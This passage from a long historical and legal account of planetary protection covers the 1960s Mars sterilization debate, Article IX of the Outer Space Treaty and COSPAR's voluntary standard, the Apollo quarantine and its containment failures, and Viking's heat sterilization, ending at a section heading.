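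As part of their case, Horowitz and his co-authors argued that blowing sand on Mars would not wear a spacecraft open for decades. They calculated that sand grains would start to roll only in winds of 145 to 250 kilometres an hour, while another researcher had put the maximum wind at 80 to 160. Sagan and colleagues replied that both figures were too uncertain to tell apart, and the two ranges do overlap. They also worried that a spacecraft hitting Mars at 6 kilometres a second would turn to powder and release whatever was inside. They wrote that a risk of 1 in 100 was not zero and that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to loosen the standard.

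Murray, Davies and Eckman argued in *Planetary Contamination II* (1967) that no American precaution could bring the chance of contamination below the level that Soviet probes had already set. They said much stricter American rules would add cost and complexity for no significant gain. They compared the problem to fallout from nuclear tests, where one nation's policy must also account for what other nations do.

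Suppose that Soviet missions together had a 1 in 100 chance of contaminating Mars and American missions a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one side would contaminate the planet would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.999), or about 1.10 percent. If the Americans spent heavily and cut their own risk tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, the total would fall only to about 1.01 percent, and it would still be 1 percent if they never launched.

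This comparison misleadingly makes the extra American effort look futile. The effort removed 0.089 percentage points of risk, and would have removed 0.090 if there had been no Soviet programme. In general, Soviet carelessness reduces the value of American care only in proportion to the chance that Soviet probes contaminate Mars anyway, which is 1 percent in this example. That chance would have to be 50 percent to halve the value of American care. So if sterilization would have been worthwhile for the Americans alone, it was almost certainly still worthwhile alongside the Soviet programme.

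Sagan and his co-authors similarly wrote that the Soviet missions would justify only a small change in policy if the Americans wanted to keep their costs in proportion to the likely benefit.

Murray and colleagues' argument is stronger if the aim is to keep the total risk under a fixed limit. With a Soviet risk of 1 in 100, no American effort could have kept the combined risk of all missions below the 1 in 1,000 that COSPAR was working with. But the amount by which the total exceeded the limit would still matter.

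They proposed letting the United States contribute a set fraction of the microbes that Soviet missions had delivered and would deliver. American standards would then loosen whenever Soviet ones turned out to be worse. Sagan's group objected that quarantine was "not an immigration policy" that matched the number of arrivals to what the planet could support, because a single organism that multiplied could be enough to contaminate it. They compared the risk to starting a forest fire, as the National Research Council later did, since one lighted match may go out but the next may start a blaze. The United States would also aim its lander at places where life was most likely, whereas Zond 2, if it hit Mars at all, had probably come down somewhere average.

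They also noticed that the two papers weakened each other's arguments. If Mars was too hostile to contaminate, Zond 2 had done no harm and Soviet practice was irrelevant.

The two sides also disagreed about what the Soviets would do next. Murray and colleagues urged every effort to get details of Zond 2 and Venera 3. Without those details, they thought the United States should accept gas and other sterilization methods that needed no heat, where necessary. Sagan's group expected a careful American programme to make the Soviets more careful, and suggested giving them batteries that could survive sterilization. Vashkov's talk five years later is consistent with that expectation, but there is no evidence that the American example influenced it.

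### Checking a rival's spacecraft

Outsiders could learn roughly where a probe had gone, but not how clean it was. Microbes on a spacecraft leave no trace that a rival can collect and measure, unlike nuclear fallout, which drifts across borders and allowed American aircraft to detect the first Soviet atomic bomb test in 1949. When Schalkowsky (1966) tried to estimate the contamination risk from Venera 3 in *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities*, his references for the Soviet mission included the magazines *Spaceflight* and *Aviation Week*.

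An inspector at the launch pad would have learned little more. Hall explains that even a spacecraft's owner cannot usefully test it for sterility after treatment, because the result would be inconclusive and the test could contaminate or damage the hardware. Engineers instead count spores before treatment and use laboratory death rates to estimate how many survive. To check the estimate, an outsider would have to take samples during assembly and see the records of the heat, radiation and gas treatments, and neither superpower offered the other access like that.

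COSPAR could only urge each country to report on its own missions, and Hall admitted that it had not achieved complete cooperation. He gives a total probability of about 4 in 100,000 that American missions up to 1971 contaminated Mars, with nearly all of the risk coming from the orbiter Mariner 9. This total does not include the two Soviet craft that had reached the surface.

This makes it hard to say which side followed the rules more closely. NASA kept and published its records, so historians know that Ranger's manager ranked sterilization fourteenth and that NASA gave it up for lunar missions. The Soviet programme may have had one or more similar episodes that Vashkov's statements to COSPAR would not reveal.

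## Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty and the voluntary COSPAR standard

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a legal duty not to contaminate the planets while they were racing each other to reach them. The duty is in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which came into force in October 1967 and now has 118 parties, according to *Toward “Safe” Chemicals and Materials on Mars*.

Under Article IX, states must study and explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination". They must also avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" caused by "the introduction of extraterrestrial matter". Where necessary, they "shall adopt appropriate measures for this purpose". The treaty does not define these terms or set a numerical limit, and it does not mention COSPAR, which had adopted its first limits three years earlier.

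### The contamination sentence, phrase by phrase

The duty falls on states. If a company contaminates Mars, any breach of the treaty is its government's.

The contamination rule in Article IX covers "studies" and "exploration", while Article I covers "exploration and use". A mining company's lawyer could argue that digging up ice to make rocket fuel is use, and so falls outside the rule. But another sentence of Article IX requires states to conduct all their activities in space with due regard for the interests of other parties, which may well include a search for life nearby. Due regard is a weaker duty than avoiding contamination, so the difference in wording could still matter.

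Article IX requires states to avoid "harmful" contamination, which implies that some contamination is acceptable. If none were, every landing on Mars would have broken the treaty, since all of them almost certainly delivered living microbes.

The half of the sentence about Earth is broader in one way, because "extraterrestrial matter" need not be alive. The term could cover toxic dust, but arguably not an Earth microbe that mutated aboard a space station and then came home. A disease that made people ill but changed little else also doesn't fit neatly under "changes in the environment", though a government seems unlikely to defend a Martian epidemic on that ground.

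Article IX requires states to adopt measures against harmful contamination "where necessary" but leaves open who decides what is necessary. In practice, each state decides for its own missions. The phrase seems to qualify only the duty to adopt measures. A state must always avoid harmful contamination, but for some missions, such as a probe to Io, it may not need special measures to do so.

The hardest phrase to interpret is "appropriate measures". It could mean reasonable precautions whose benefits justify their cost, in which case a government could drop an expensive sterilization step once it had concluded that the step achieved little. It could also mean the precautions that the relevant experts recommend, in which case the government would have to persuade the experts first. Under either reading, the appropriate measures can change as scientists learn more.

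### Harm to what?

Lawyers and scientists have read "harmful contamination" as harm to science, to people and their activities, or to the other world itself.

States' behaviour favours the first reading. Under the usual rules for interpreting treaties, later practice counts if it shows that the parties agree on what the words mean. For decades, space agencies have set their controls according to how much a place matters to research on life and its origins. COSPAR's policy also explicitly excludes planetary environments and cultural heritage sites. However, only a small minority of the 118 parties have ever sent a mission to another planet, and the others' silence is weak evidence that they agree.

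The second reading would cover damage to other countries' astronauts, equipment or supplies. *Toward “Safe” Chemicals and Materials on Mars* points out that crewed missions will unavoidably release chemicals and materials there, while COSPAR's guidelines restrict only microbes. COSPAR requests inventories of organic materials, but these don't limit what a mission releases. The word "contamination" isn't limited to biology, and CETEX's main worries about the Moon had been chemical and radioactive.

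Supporters of the third reading can cite the treaty's grammar, since states must avoid "their" harmful contamination, and "their" refers to the celestial bodies, not to research on them. But the drafters used "environment" only for Earth, which suggests that they meant something narrower for other celestial bodies. Applying this reading would also require a way to tell harmful changes from the ordinary effects of landing on a planet, and neither the treaty nor COSPAR's policy provides one. *Space Research Ethics* notes that COSPAR judges missions mainly by the value of astrobiology research, which falls short of a full ethical evaluation.

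Harm to science is therefore the best-supported meaning, but it need not be the only one. A possible test came in 2011, when Russia launched Phobos-Grunt, a probe bound for a moon of Mars. According to the National Academies, some scientists and lawyers said the mission violated COSPAR's guidelines and even Article IX. The spacecraft never left Earth orbit, so the dispute was never resolved.

### Private missions and Article VI

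Article VI makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies.

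A government can't escape Article IX by letting a company fly the mission, because Article VI requires states to authorize and supervise private space activities. But the treaty does not specify what authorization must involve or how closely a state must supervise. A launch licence might satisfy the duty to authorize while providing little supervision.

The National Academies found in 2018 that the US Federal Aviation Administration licensed private launches and re-entries but had no authority over what a company did on another world. That April, the House of Representatives passed a bill under which the federal government "shall not presume" that all American obligations under the treaty also bind private bodies. Such a law could change a company's obligations to its own government, but it could not release the United States from its obligations to other countries.

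### How a scientific committee came to fill in the details

COSPAR's work on contamination predates Article IX, although COSPAR describes its Panel on Planetary Protection as the only international mechanism set up in response to the article. Governments that had just accepted the article's vague duty therefore already had a detailed standard available.

The United Nations has left COSPAR to maintain the planetary protection policy. In 2017 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space noted COSPAR's long-standing role in maintaining the policy "as a reference standard for spacefaring nations and in guiding compliance" with Article IX (Coustenis, Hedman and Doran, 2024, *Briefing on recent activities by the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection*). In 2019 the committee advised states to consider safety measures against harmful contamination and to draw on existing practices. COSPAR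 and the committee had also discussed a closer relationship, but by 2018 they had decided it was not appropriate for the time being.

The 2017 wording gives COSPAR's policy some official standing by noting the committee's role, but it does not adopt the committee's rules. Lawyers call such standards "soft law" because states follow them without a legal obligation. Following the policy gives a state a good argument that its measures are appropriate. A state that departs from it has not necessarily broken the treaty, though it may have to explain why its own measures are good enough.

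COSPAR has recently taken steps to support this view. In an editorial on the new version of the policy, COSPAR (2024) explained that it had added the words "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard" so that nobody could describe the policy as mandatory for meeting Article IX. It also replaced "requirements" with "guidelines". The change is not quite complete, because under COSPAR's 2026 policy everyone operating beyond Earth orbit still "must implement controls".

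### Who sits on the Panel, and how a rule changes

COSPAR's members are national scientific institutions and international scientific unions, not governments. Until its reform in 2017, COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection had no formal members apart from a chair and vice-chairs. The participants were whoever came to the meeting, and an amendment went forward if nobody there objected. COSPAR created a fixed membership to make sure the agencies affected by the rules could take part.

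In mid-2026 the Panel had twelve members appointed by space agencies, nine scientists, a chair and two vice-chairs. The chair and vice-chairs are not allowed to represent an authority responsible for treaty compliance. In 2018, by contrast, one of the new vice-chairs was the European Space Agency's planetary protection officer. Agency members serve indefinitely, while the scientists serve four-year terms that COSPAR can renew once. Some of the scientists also work for state space organizations, including one at the China Academy of Space Technology.

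A change to the policy normally goes through five stages:

1. Someone raises an issue with the Panel's chair, often because of new research, a new kind of mission or advice from a national body.
2. A subcommittee or workshop reviews the published science and consults other researchers.
3. The Panel agrees on the wording and endorses it.
4. COSPAR's Bureau, a nine-member executive, validates the change. The policy also gives a role to the Council, which represents COSPAR's member institutions.
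5. COSPAR publishes the new text in its journal, *Space Research Today*.

Most of the work happens in the first three stages. The Panel left changes for the outer Solar System out of the 2024 version to wait for published research and a consensus to support them. It discussed the changes in London in April 2024 and in Cologne a year later, and endorsed them in October 2025. The Bureau approved the new version in 32 days, compared with 19 for the 2024 version. The new guidelines do not apply to missions that were already on their way or in advanced development.

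The Panel endorsed a proposed update to the Mars rules on 29 September 2026 (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*), but under the Panel's terms the Bureau still had to validate it.

The science behind the rules has come mostly from the United States. The National Academies said that NASA's and COSPAR's policies arguably derived "almost exclusively" from the advice of the Academies' own Space Studies Board. The board was describing its own influence, but the way its advice reached COSPAR is easy to trace. When NASA planned a new kind of mission, it asked the board for advice, wrote that advice into its own policy and forwarded it to COSPAR, where the board also served as the American national committee. By 2018 the National Academies saw some of this influence moving to Europe, where the European Commission was funding work on the outer Solar System.

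### Making the standard binding at home

A voluntary international standard can become compulsory once an agency writes it into its own rules or a government writes it into a licence.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Policy Directive 8700.1F | NASA | General policy on safety and mission success |
| NASA Procedural Requirements 8715.24 | NASA employees | Procedures for robotic missions |
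| NASA Standard 8719.27 | NASA projects | Detailed technical requirements |
| European standards ECSS-Q-ST-70-55C to 58C | Projects that adopt them | Measuring microbes, killing them with hydrogen peroxide or dry heat, and running cleanrooms |
| UK Outer Space Act 1986 | Holders of British licences | Licence conditions against contaminating space or harming Earth's environment |

*NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) describes the American hierarchy of planetary protection rules. A policy directive states the aim, the procedural requirements turn it into tasks for a mission, and the technical standard adds the engineering detail. The first page of NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (document 8715.24, 2021) states in capitals that compliance is mandatory for NASA employees. The document does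 not bind a private company flying its own mission.

Those provisions were due to expire on 24 September 2026. It is unclear whether NASA extended them, replaced them or let them lapse. The date alone doesn't show that they lapsed, because NASA's list of directives in May 2026 still included several documents that should have expired in 2024 or 2025.

Five days after the expiry date, Cowing published the directive in which NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called for a new approach based on risk estimates. According to Blizovsky's Hebrew-language article *Towards Crewed Missions* (2026), missions that search for life are to keep the existing requirements, and recommendations for making the change were due by December. Isaacman thus evidently assumed that NASA still had requirements to keep. The directive started a revision of the old rules but did not fully replace them.

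The European standards serve a different purpose from NASA's procedural requirements. According to COSPAR (2024), they describe how to count microbes, sterilize hardware and operate a cleanroom, which gives engineers in different countries common methods. The limits for a particular mission come from its planetary protection category.

Japan's space agency, JAXA, has its own internal policy. It presented its review organization and the pre-launch review of its work at the Panel's January 2026 meeting in Athens. The National Academies reported in 2018 that Japanese missions had followed COSPAR's guidelines.

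China's domestic rules are harder to determine. The China National Space Administration has had a representative on the Panel since 2018 and presented its planned Mars sample-return mission at the Athens meeting. This shows that China is taking part in the international discussion, but not what rules its engineers must follow or who can stop a launch if they break them.

### Why agencies comply without a penalty

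The National Academies concluded that spacefaring nations had "largely complied" with COSPAR's guidelines. Its examples included all of the European Space Agency's missions, India's Mars orbiter and certain Russian missions. Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues (2026) likewise call the guidelines "globally supported" in *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy*, although most of them are Panel members and can be expected to view its work favourably.

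Agencies have practical reasons to follow a common standard. They often fly instruments on each other's spacecraft, and the standard saves them from negotiating cleanliness requirements for every mission. An agency that ignored it could become an unattractive partner. Scientific reputation matters too. If a mission found any sign of life on Mars, scientists would first ask whether the spacecraft had brought it, and a team with poor records would have trouble answering.

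Compliance is also often cheap. COSPAR places no technical constraints on one-way missions to the Moon, though it asks for documentation. Even for Mars missions, Blizovsky reports that the European Space Agency estimated protection measures at up to about 5 percent of the cost of landing its Rosalind Franklin rover, and less than 1 percent for its Trace Gas Orbiter. Five percent of a large mission's cost is still a lot of money, but a public dispute over Article IX may be worse for an agency than spending it.

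These incentives are strongest for a scientific agency that wants partners and plans to search for life. They are much weaker for a company with no interest in either, or for an agency under pressure to launch on time. A good record among scientific agencies is therefore limited evidence of how well the system would work with an operator that saw no benefit in complying.

The record is also hard to check, as it was during the space race, and COSPAR still has no inspectors or penalties. A government could complain to another under the treaty, and might take the case to the International Court of Justice if both accepted the court's jurisdiction. But it would first need evidence about the other's spacecraft.

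The 2024 revision slightly weakened outside scrutiny. The previous version recommended that members send COSPAR information about their procedures and calculations. Now the operator should make its case to the authority that authorizes the mission, and COSPAR expects only a higher-level report. In its editorial, COSPAR said it wanted to limit the perception that it was a regulator and to avoid concerns about holding confidential information. Both reasons are understandable, but outside scientists may now see less of the evidence that a spacecraft was clean.

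The national authority may itself be the agency flying the mission, which creates a conflict of interest. NASA's handbook describes how the agency moved its planetary protection office in 2017 from the directorate that runs its science missions to the one responsible for safety. The move reduced the conflict, but the office still answers to the same administrator.

Agency seats on the Panel create a similar conflict at the international level. Agencies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, but they also want rules that are cheap to follow. The 2026 changes suggest that they don't always get them, since the Panel put all icy worlds in Category III by default and left it to each mission team to justify the more lenient Category II. But the Panel's independence would be limited whoever its members were, because if a major agency loosens its own requirements, COSPAR can refuse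 to change the international policy to match but cannot make the agency follow it.

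## The Apollo quarantine and the rules for samples brought to Earth

Article IX also requires states to protect the Earth from "extraterrestrial matter". The United States had to work out how to do this before the treaty existed, because it planned to land astronauts on the Moon by the end of the 1960s and bring them back with lunar rock.

### Who wanted a quarantine

CETEX discussed back contamination in 1958 but did not consider it a serious danger, as Ray notes. But in June 1962 the US Space Science Board recommended that NASA quarantine returning astronauts and samples, because alien organisms could cause "a disaster of enormous significance to mankind". NASA did little in response. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions, the danger seemed remote and the life sciences had no advocate inside the agency.

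NASA began paying more attention to lunar organisms after Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about them at a budget hearing in April 1963, and it promised to study the matter. In July 1964 the Space Science Board held a two-day conference with NASA, the Army, the Department of Agriculture and the National Institutes of Health. The participants thought that lunar microbes might kill life on Earth or outgrow it, as crabgrass takes over a lawn. They wanted NASA to isolate the astronauts for at least three weeks and test lunar material on plants and animals. They assumed that any organism able to infect the Earth would eventually escape, so the quarantine had to hold it until somebody could develop a vaccine.

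Other agencies then claimed legal authority over the returning astronauts, as Carter (2001) describes in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*. The Department of Agriculture cited the threat to plants, and the Department of the Interior cited its duty to protect fish and wildlife. The Public Health Service had the power to keep infectious diseases out of the country. James Goddard, who ran its Communicable Disease Center, warned that immigration officials would not let the astronauts in unless NASA changed its recovery plans.

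Some people who asked for a quarantine also had professional reasons to want one. The historian Dagomar Degroot reconstructed the programme in a 2023 study in the journal *Isis*. Felton (2023), in *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*, quotes Degroot's argument that exobiologists, whose new field attracted much ridicule, presented themselves as the only people who could manage spaceflight's gravest risks. Politicians had little to gain by opposing them. NASA's deputy administrator, Robert Seamans, told Congress in 1966 that the probability of contamination was very low but "we, of course, must not take any risks", a standard NASA could have met only by not sending astronauts to the Moon.

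### The committee, the regulation and the laboratory

The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination began work in 1966 under David Sencer of the Public Health Service. Five of its eleven original members came from NASA, three from the Public Health Service, and one each from the Department of Agriculture, the Department of the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could impose requirements on the Apollo programme, but most of the engineers and lunar scientists in Houston took the danger much less seriously than its members did.

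In 1969, before Apollo 11 flew, NASA adopted a regulation, later known as the Extra-Terrestrial Exposure Law, that gave it legal authority to quarantine people and property. The regulation classed any person, animal or object that had touched another celestial body or entered its atmosphere as "extraterrestrially exposed." The term also covered anyone who touched, came near or was indirectly exposed to such a person or object, which could have included much of the recovery ship's crew.

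The Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston began in February 1964 as a proposal for a clean room about ten feet square, where lunar rocks would be protected from contamination. By October 1965 the planners also wanted to protect the Earth from anything harmful in the rocks, and the proposal had grown to an 86,000-square-foot building. They expected it to cost $9.1 million, plus $7 million for special equipment. The two purposes required different air pressures. Geologists wanted higher pressure inside the laboratory than outside, so that air would flow away from the samples. The laboratory instead used the lower pressure that biologists wanted, so that air would flow inwards and keep microbes from drifting out.

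### The plan from the Moon to release

The final plan had six stages:

1. Before leaving lunar orbit, the astronauts vacuum their suits and leave as much dust as possible in the lunar module. A current of oxygen from the command module helps to keep the dust out.
2. During the 63-hour flight home, the canisters that absorb carbon dioxide also filter particles from the cabin air.
3. After splashdown, the recovery crew tosses plastic coveralls with respirators into the capsule. The astronauts put them on before climbing out.
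4. Aboard the recovery ship, the astronauts enter a converted travel trailer, which carries them by sea, air and road to the laboratory.
5. The astronauts stay isolated until 21 days after their exposure to lunar material. The samples stay until biologists finish their tests, 50 to 80 days after arrival.
6. The interagency committee reviews the results and approves release or extends the quarantine.

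The committee estimated that reliable tests would use 1.2 kilograms of lunar material. Scientists had asked that testing consume no more than 5 percent of what came back, so a crew would need to collect at least 24 kilograms, roughly the planned load.

The plan also allowed doctors to break the quarantine in a medical emergency. Carl Sagan and a colleague pointed out that an astronaut who became seriously ill from a lunar microbe would therefore go to a hospital just when isolation mattered most.

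### Opening the hatch at sea

The largest gap in the quarantine came after splashdown, before the astronauts reached the trailer. A valve blew cabin air out of the capsule, and the astronauts then had to open the hatch to get out. The committee wanted the recovery ship to hoist the closed capsule aboard with the crew inside, and it wanted a biological filter on the valve.

NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston resisted both ideas. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, its engineers worried that the ship might drop the capsule, that an effective filter would restrict the crew's ventilation too much, and that attaching one in a rough sea would endanger the recovery team. They also remembered that Gus Grissom had nearly drowned when his Mercury capsule sank.

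In April 1969 Sencer wrote to NASA's administrator that if organisms could escape during recovery, the rest of the elaborate quarantine was useless. The committee had considered asking NASA to postpone the landing, but instead it demanded a filter on later missions, and on the first one only if adding it caused no delay. In May the committee found the recovery plan generally acceptable for Apollo 11.

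The engineers had good reason to open the hatch in the Pacific, because drowning was a known danger to the three crew members and most scientists doubted that the Moon had any life. But if lunar life was unlikely enough to justify that choice, it was hard to justify so large a laboratory to contain it. Isolating the crew there could still have stopped a disease that spread only between people, but it would have done little about an organism that had already begun to multiply in the ocean.

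### Leaks in Houston

NASA knew the laboratory was in poor shape. In December 1968, an inspection team listed 140 deficiencies. During a simulation in March 1969, containment failed in every laboratory in the building and all the mice died.

Apollo 11 splashed down on 24 July. The astronauts found seawater inside their isolation garments, which suggests they leaked. The next day a photo technician picked up a film magazine that had fallen on the lunar surface and found his hand covered in black dust. Around the beginning of August, two technicians went into quarantine after a glove burst on the vacuum chamber where samples were handled. A few days later a leaking steam sterilizer exposed four more people. Felton puts the final number in quarantine at 24. After Apollo 12, a torn glove sent 11 geologists into quarantine with the astronauts.

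Other breaches went unreported. The National Research Council explained in *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) that many of the staff considered the Moon obviously sterile and had little patience with the rules. They also knew that the capsule's hatch was opened at sea for the astronauts' safety, which made strict security in Houston seem less important and made them less careful.

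Meanwhile, biologists injected lunar material into germ-free mice, added it to cultures and exposed other animals and plants to it. They found no lunar organisms and only minor abnormalities. Some plants grew faster, apparently because they could easily absorb nutrients from the dust. The astronauts left quarantine on the evening of 10 August, and the committee cleared the samples for release on 12 September.

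In January 1970 the committee recommended ending quarantine for crews. The Space Science Board kept it for Apollo 13, which was heading for the lunar highlands, where nobody had yet taken samples. Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because its crew planned to drill a deep core, then ended it in April 1971. For Apollo 15, biologists ran a third as many tests, according to NASA's *Biomedical Results of Apollo*. NASA revoked the regulation in 1977.

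### What a clean result could show

Degroot concluded that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". The National Research Council had already judged it a failure because dangerous lunar microbes, if there had been any, would have infected the Earth in both the Pacific and Houston.

The astronauts and mice stayed healthy, which was good evidence that the samples were harmless. But their health could not show whether the containment worked, because there were no lunar microbes to contain.

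To test the containment, NASA needed to release something inside the laboratory and see whether it got out. John Hodge, who led the inspection team, suggested *Coxiella burnetii*, a hardy bacterium that causes Q fever and can infect a person with fewer than ten cells. NASA managers objected and the committee advised against it, because a leak might have made thousands of people ill just before the Moon landing. Safer tests with mock contaminants went badly, and in February 1969 a filter let some of them out into the parking lot. These rehearsals and the leaks during the missions are the best evidence of how well the containment worked, and they support Degroot's verdict.

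An escaped lunar organism could have caused a disaster only if it had survived and multiplied in seawater or in a living host. Nobody knows how likely that would have been, so the leaks do not show how close the Earth would have come to an epidemic if there had been life on the Moon.

The planners knew the barrier was imperfect. Wolf Vishniac, the National Academy's representative on the committee, argued that if exploration continued, any extraterrestrial organisms would eventually reach Earth however strict the precautions. He wanted the tests to look only for organisms that posed a clear danger, which would also have left more rock for geologists. NASA nevertheless assured the public that it could protect the planet, according to Sarah Scoles in DT Next's *Cosmic luck*, when it could have defended a partial quarantine as better than none. Time's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?*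 quotes the microbiologist Martin Alexander, who had heard people connected with Apollo call the quarantine "a sham" and say that the public needed comforting.

### Restricted Earth return

The current COSPAR policy closes several of the gaps in the Apollo plan, at least on paper. Restricted Earth return, the strict branch of Category V, covers every sample return from Mars. The policy makes four main demands beyond its ban on a destructive impact:

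- **Break the chain of contact.** Any hardware exposed to unsterilized particles from the other world must be sterilized or contained before it reaches the Earth or the Moon. A capsule that vented its cabin air into the atmosphere would fail.
- **Leave Earth clean.** A Mars mission must normally meet the strict Category IVb limits on its way out, so that nobody mistakes an Earth microbe in the sample for a Martian one. NASA had a similar worry in 1969, when it isolated the astronauts before launch partly because an ordinary illness might later have looked lunar.
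- **Test or sterilize before sharing.** Scientists must look for life and biological hazards, or use a proven sterilization method, before they distribute any part of the sample under controlled conditions.
- **Abandon the sample if containment fails.** If the container seems compromised and sterilization is impossible, the spacecraft must not come back.

The last demand is realistic for a robot, but NASA could hardly have told the crew of Apollo 11 to stay away.

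Better engineering cannot solve the scientific problem with the testing requirement. COSPAR admits that a universal hazard test might not be credible before scientists have examined the samples for evidence of life, and that they could design more realistic tests after studying a particular organism. The mouse and plant experiments of 1969 had the same limitation, since they could detect some kinds of harm to the species tested but could not rule out harm to other species.

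### Six questions for asteroids and icy worlds

Samples from small bodies and icy worlds do not all need containment. COSPAR uses a test that the National Research Council proposed in 1998. For each body, scientists ask whether the preponderance of evidence indicates that:

1. it never had liquid water;
2. it never had an energy source that living things could use;
3. it never had enough organic matter, or suitable carbon compounds and chemical partners, to support life;
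4. it was heated above 160°C after its liquid water disappeared;
5. it has received enough radiation to sterilize Earth-like life;
6. equivalent material already reaches the Earth naturally, for instance in meteorites.

The return is restricted, meaning the sample needs special containment, only if the answer to all six questions is "no" or "uncertain".

Counting "uncertain" as "no" makes the test cautious about places scientists know little about. But "preponderance" usually means only that something is more likely than not. A team 60 percent confident that radiation had sterilized a moon could arguably answer "yes" to the fifth question, even if unsure about the other five. That seems a weak standard for a decision that could affect the whole biosphere, although reviewers could insist on stronger evidence in practice.

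This test does not apply to Mars. Martian meteorites land on Earth, so applying the sixth question would lead to an awkward argument about whether a rock blasted off Mars by an impact is equivalent to soil collected there and sealed in a tube.

### How small a risk of release?

COSPAR's section on restricted return sets no numerical limit on the chance that a sample escapes. In 2012 a European Science Foundation study group proposed that, for Mars samples, the chance of releasing a single unsterilized particle 0.01 micrometres or more across should be below 1 in a million. The size threshold is low enough to include viruses and the virus-like particles that some bacteria use to exchange genes. The group based the probability on a judgment about what risk people should accept, since nobody knows whether Mars has any life that could escape.

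The chance of harm would be lower than the chance of release, because a released particle might be lifeless dust. Confirming a chance of 1 in a million by experience would take an enormous number of missions, so engineers would have to calculate it from the failure rates of seals, heat shields and laboratory equipment. Apollo's unreported breaches suggest that they should also include failures by the people who handle the samples.

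### Plans for Mars samples in late 2026

NASA has not announced how it will bring back the samples Perseverance has been collecting. Cowing (2026) reports in *Possible News From The Committee on Astrobiology and Planetary Sciences Meeting* that the agency's original plan collapsed because of rising costs and delays. In 2025 the agency considered two other ways of landing the equipment needed to retrieve the samples. The White House budget office tried to cancel the project for fiscal year 2026 and again for 2027, although some of the money was later restored. Isaacman's September directive does not mention returned samples.

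Under the original plan, the European Space Agency was to supply the spacecraft that would carry NASA's samples from Mars to Earth. Its part in the project therefore depends on someone getting the samples off the Martian surface. The agency's Rosalind Franklin rover is due to launch in 2028 and land in 2030, but it will study its samples on Mars and not return them to Earth.

China therefore looks likely to be the first to bring samples back from Mars. It plans to launch Tianwen-3 in late 2028 and return the samples around 2031, so its receiving laboratory would have to be ready in about five years. Apollo's laboratory also took about five years: two for planning, one for construction and two for staffing and training. The National Research Council found widespread agreement that this was not enough time. But China may have started well before now, and it has fewer problems to solve because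 Tianwen-3 carries no astronauts.

Some people would rather keep Martian samples off Earth. Degroot has suggested that studying any Martian life on Mars would be slower and more expensive but could be safer. An invasive-species biologist and a former Pentagon strategist want NASA to build a containment laboratory on the Moon, according to Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*. A mission delivering Martian samples there would still count as a restricted Earth return under COSPAR's policy, which treats Earth and the Moon as a single environment so that people can travel freely between them.

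## Viking: heat sterilization and the easing that followed

While NASA was winding down the Apollo quarantine, it was preparing to land on Mars for the first time. Its earlier Mars missions had complied with the planetary rules by avoiding impact, which a lander could not do. Viking's two spacecraft, each with an orbiter and a lander, left Earth in 1975 and arrived in the summer of 1976. The landers carried instruments to look for living microbes in the soil, so Earth microbes aboard could spoil the experiment as well as contaminate the planet.

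By then COSPAR's main limit was on the chance of contaminating Mars, not the chance that an organism was aboard. According to NASA's history, COSPAR allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance for all missions combined, and the American share was 4.4 in 10,000. NASA in turn allowed each Viking spacecraft a 1 in 10,000 chance (Wolfson, 1977, *Post-Viking Planetary Protection Requirements Study*).

To show that Viking complied, NASA had to estimate how likely an Earth microbe was to grow and spread once it was released on Mars. In 1970 a Space Science Board study put the chance at 3 in a billion. NASA consulted the board and chose a more cautious figure for Viking, 1 in a million.

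### Building a lander for the oven

NASA considered sterilizing the landers with ethylene oxide, the gas it had used on Ranger, but chose dry heat because engineers could control it better. Each lander had about 61,000 parts. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory oversaw tests of more than 40,000 parts of 262 types to find ones that could stand the heat. Some solders turned brittle, capacitors could explode, and bolts could work loose because they expanded at a different rate from the holes around them. Engineers designed a new tape recorder made almost entirely of metal, including the tape. They chose nickel-cadmium batteries over lighter silver-zinc ones, which leaked after heating.

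The cost of sterilization is hard to separate from that of the whole mission, which was about $1 billion. The biology package cost $59 million and the instrument that analysed organic compounds cost $41 million, but both would have been expensive even without baking. A contract to manage the quarantine work and the laboratory that counted microbes was worth only $1 million, but it did not include redesigning parts.

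People who worked on Viking also disagreed about how much trouble the heat caused. Israel Taback, an engineer who advised NASA, called heat sterilization "a clean and relatively painless solution". Many of the mission's engineers opposed their colleagues' proposals to test parts at higher temperatures, up to 145°C.

Baking also limited the search for life. Biologists wanted to offer Martian microbes glucose, which most known organisms can eat, but it would have broken down in the oven. They dropped another experiment because it needed an enzyme.

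Heat sterilization probably damaged one instrument. The organic analyser on the first lander passed its own heat test, then developed a leak while the whole lander was baking. Replacing it would have meant opening the sealed lander, baking it again and possibly missing the launch window, so NASA left it in place and lost some of the most sensitive measurements. The analyser on the second lander made similar measurements but eventually failed on Mars after an electrical discharge. Its technical manager, Dale Rushneck, suspected that heat had weakened the insulating material, but nobody proved it. The leak is better evidence of heat damage than anything from Ranger. But NASA credited the tougher parts with making both landers more reliable and longer-lived.

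### Thirty hours at 111.7°C

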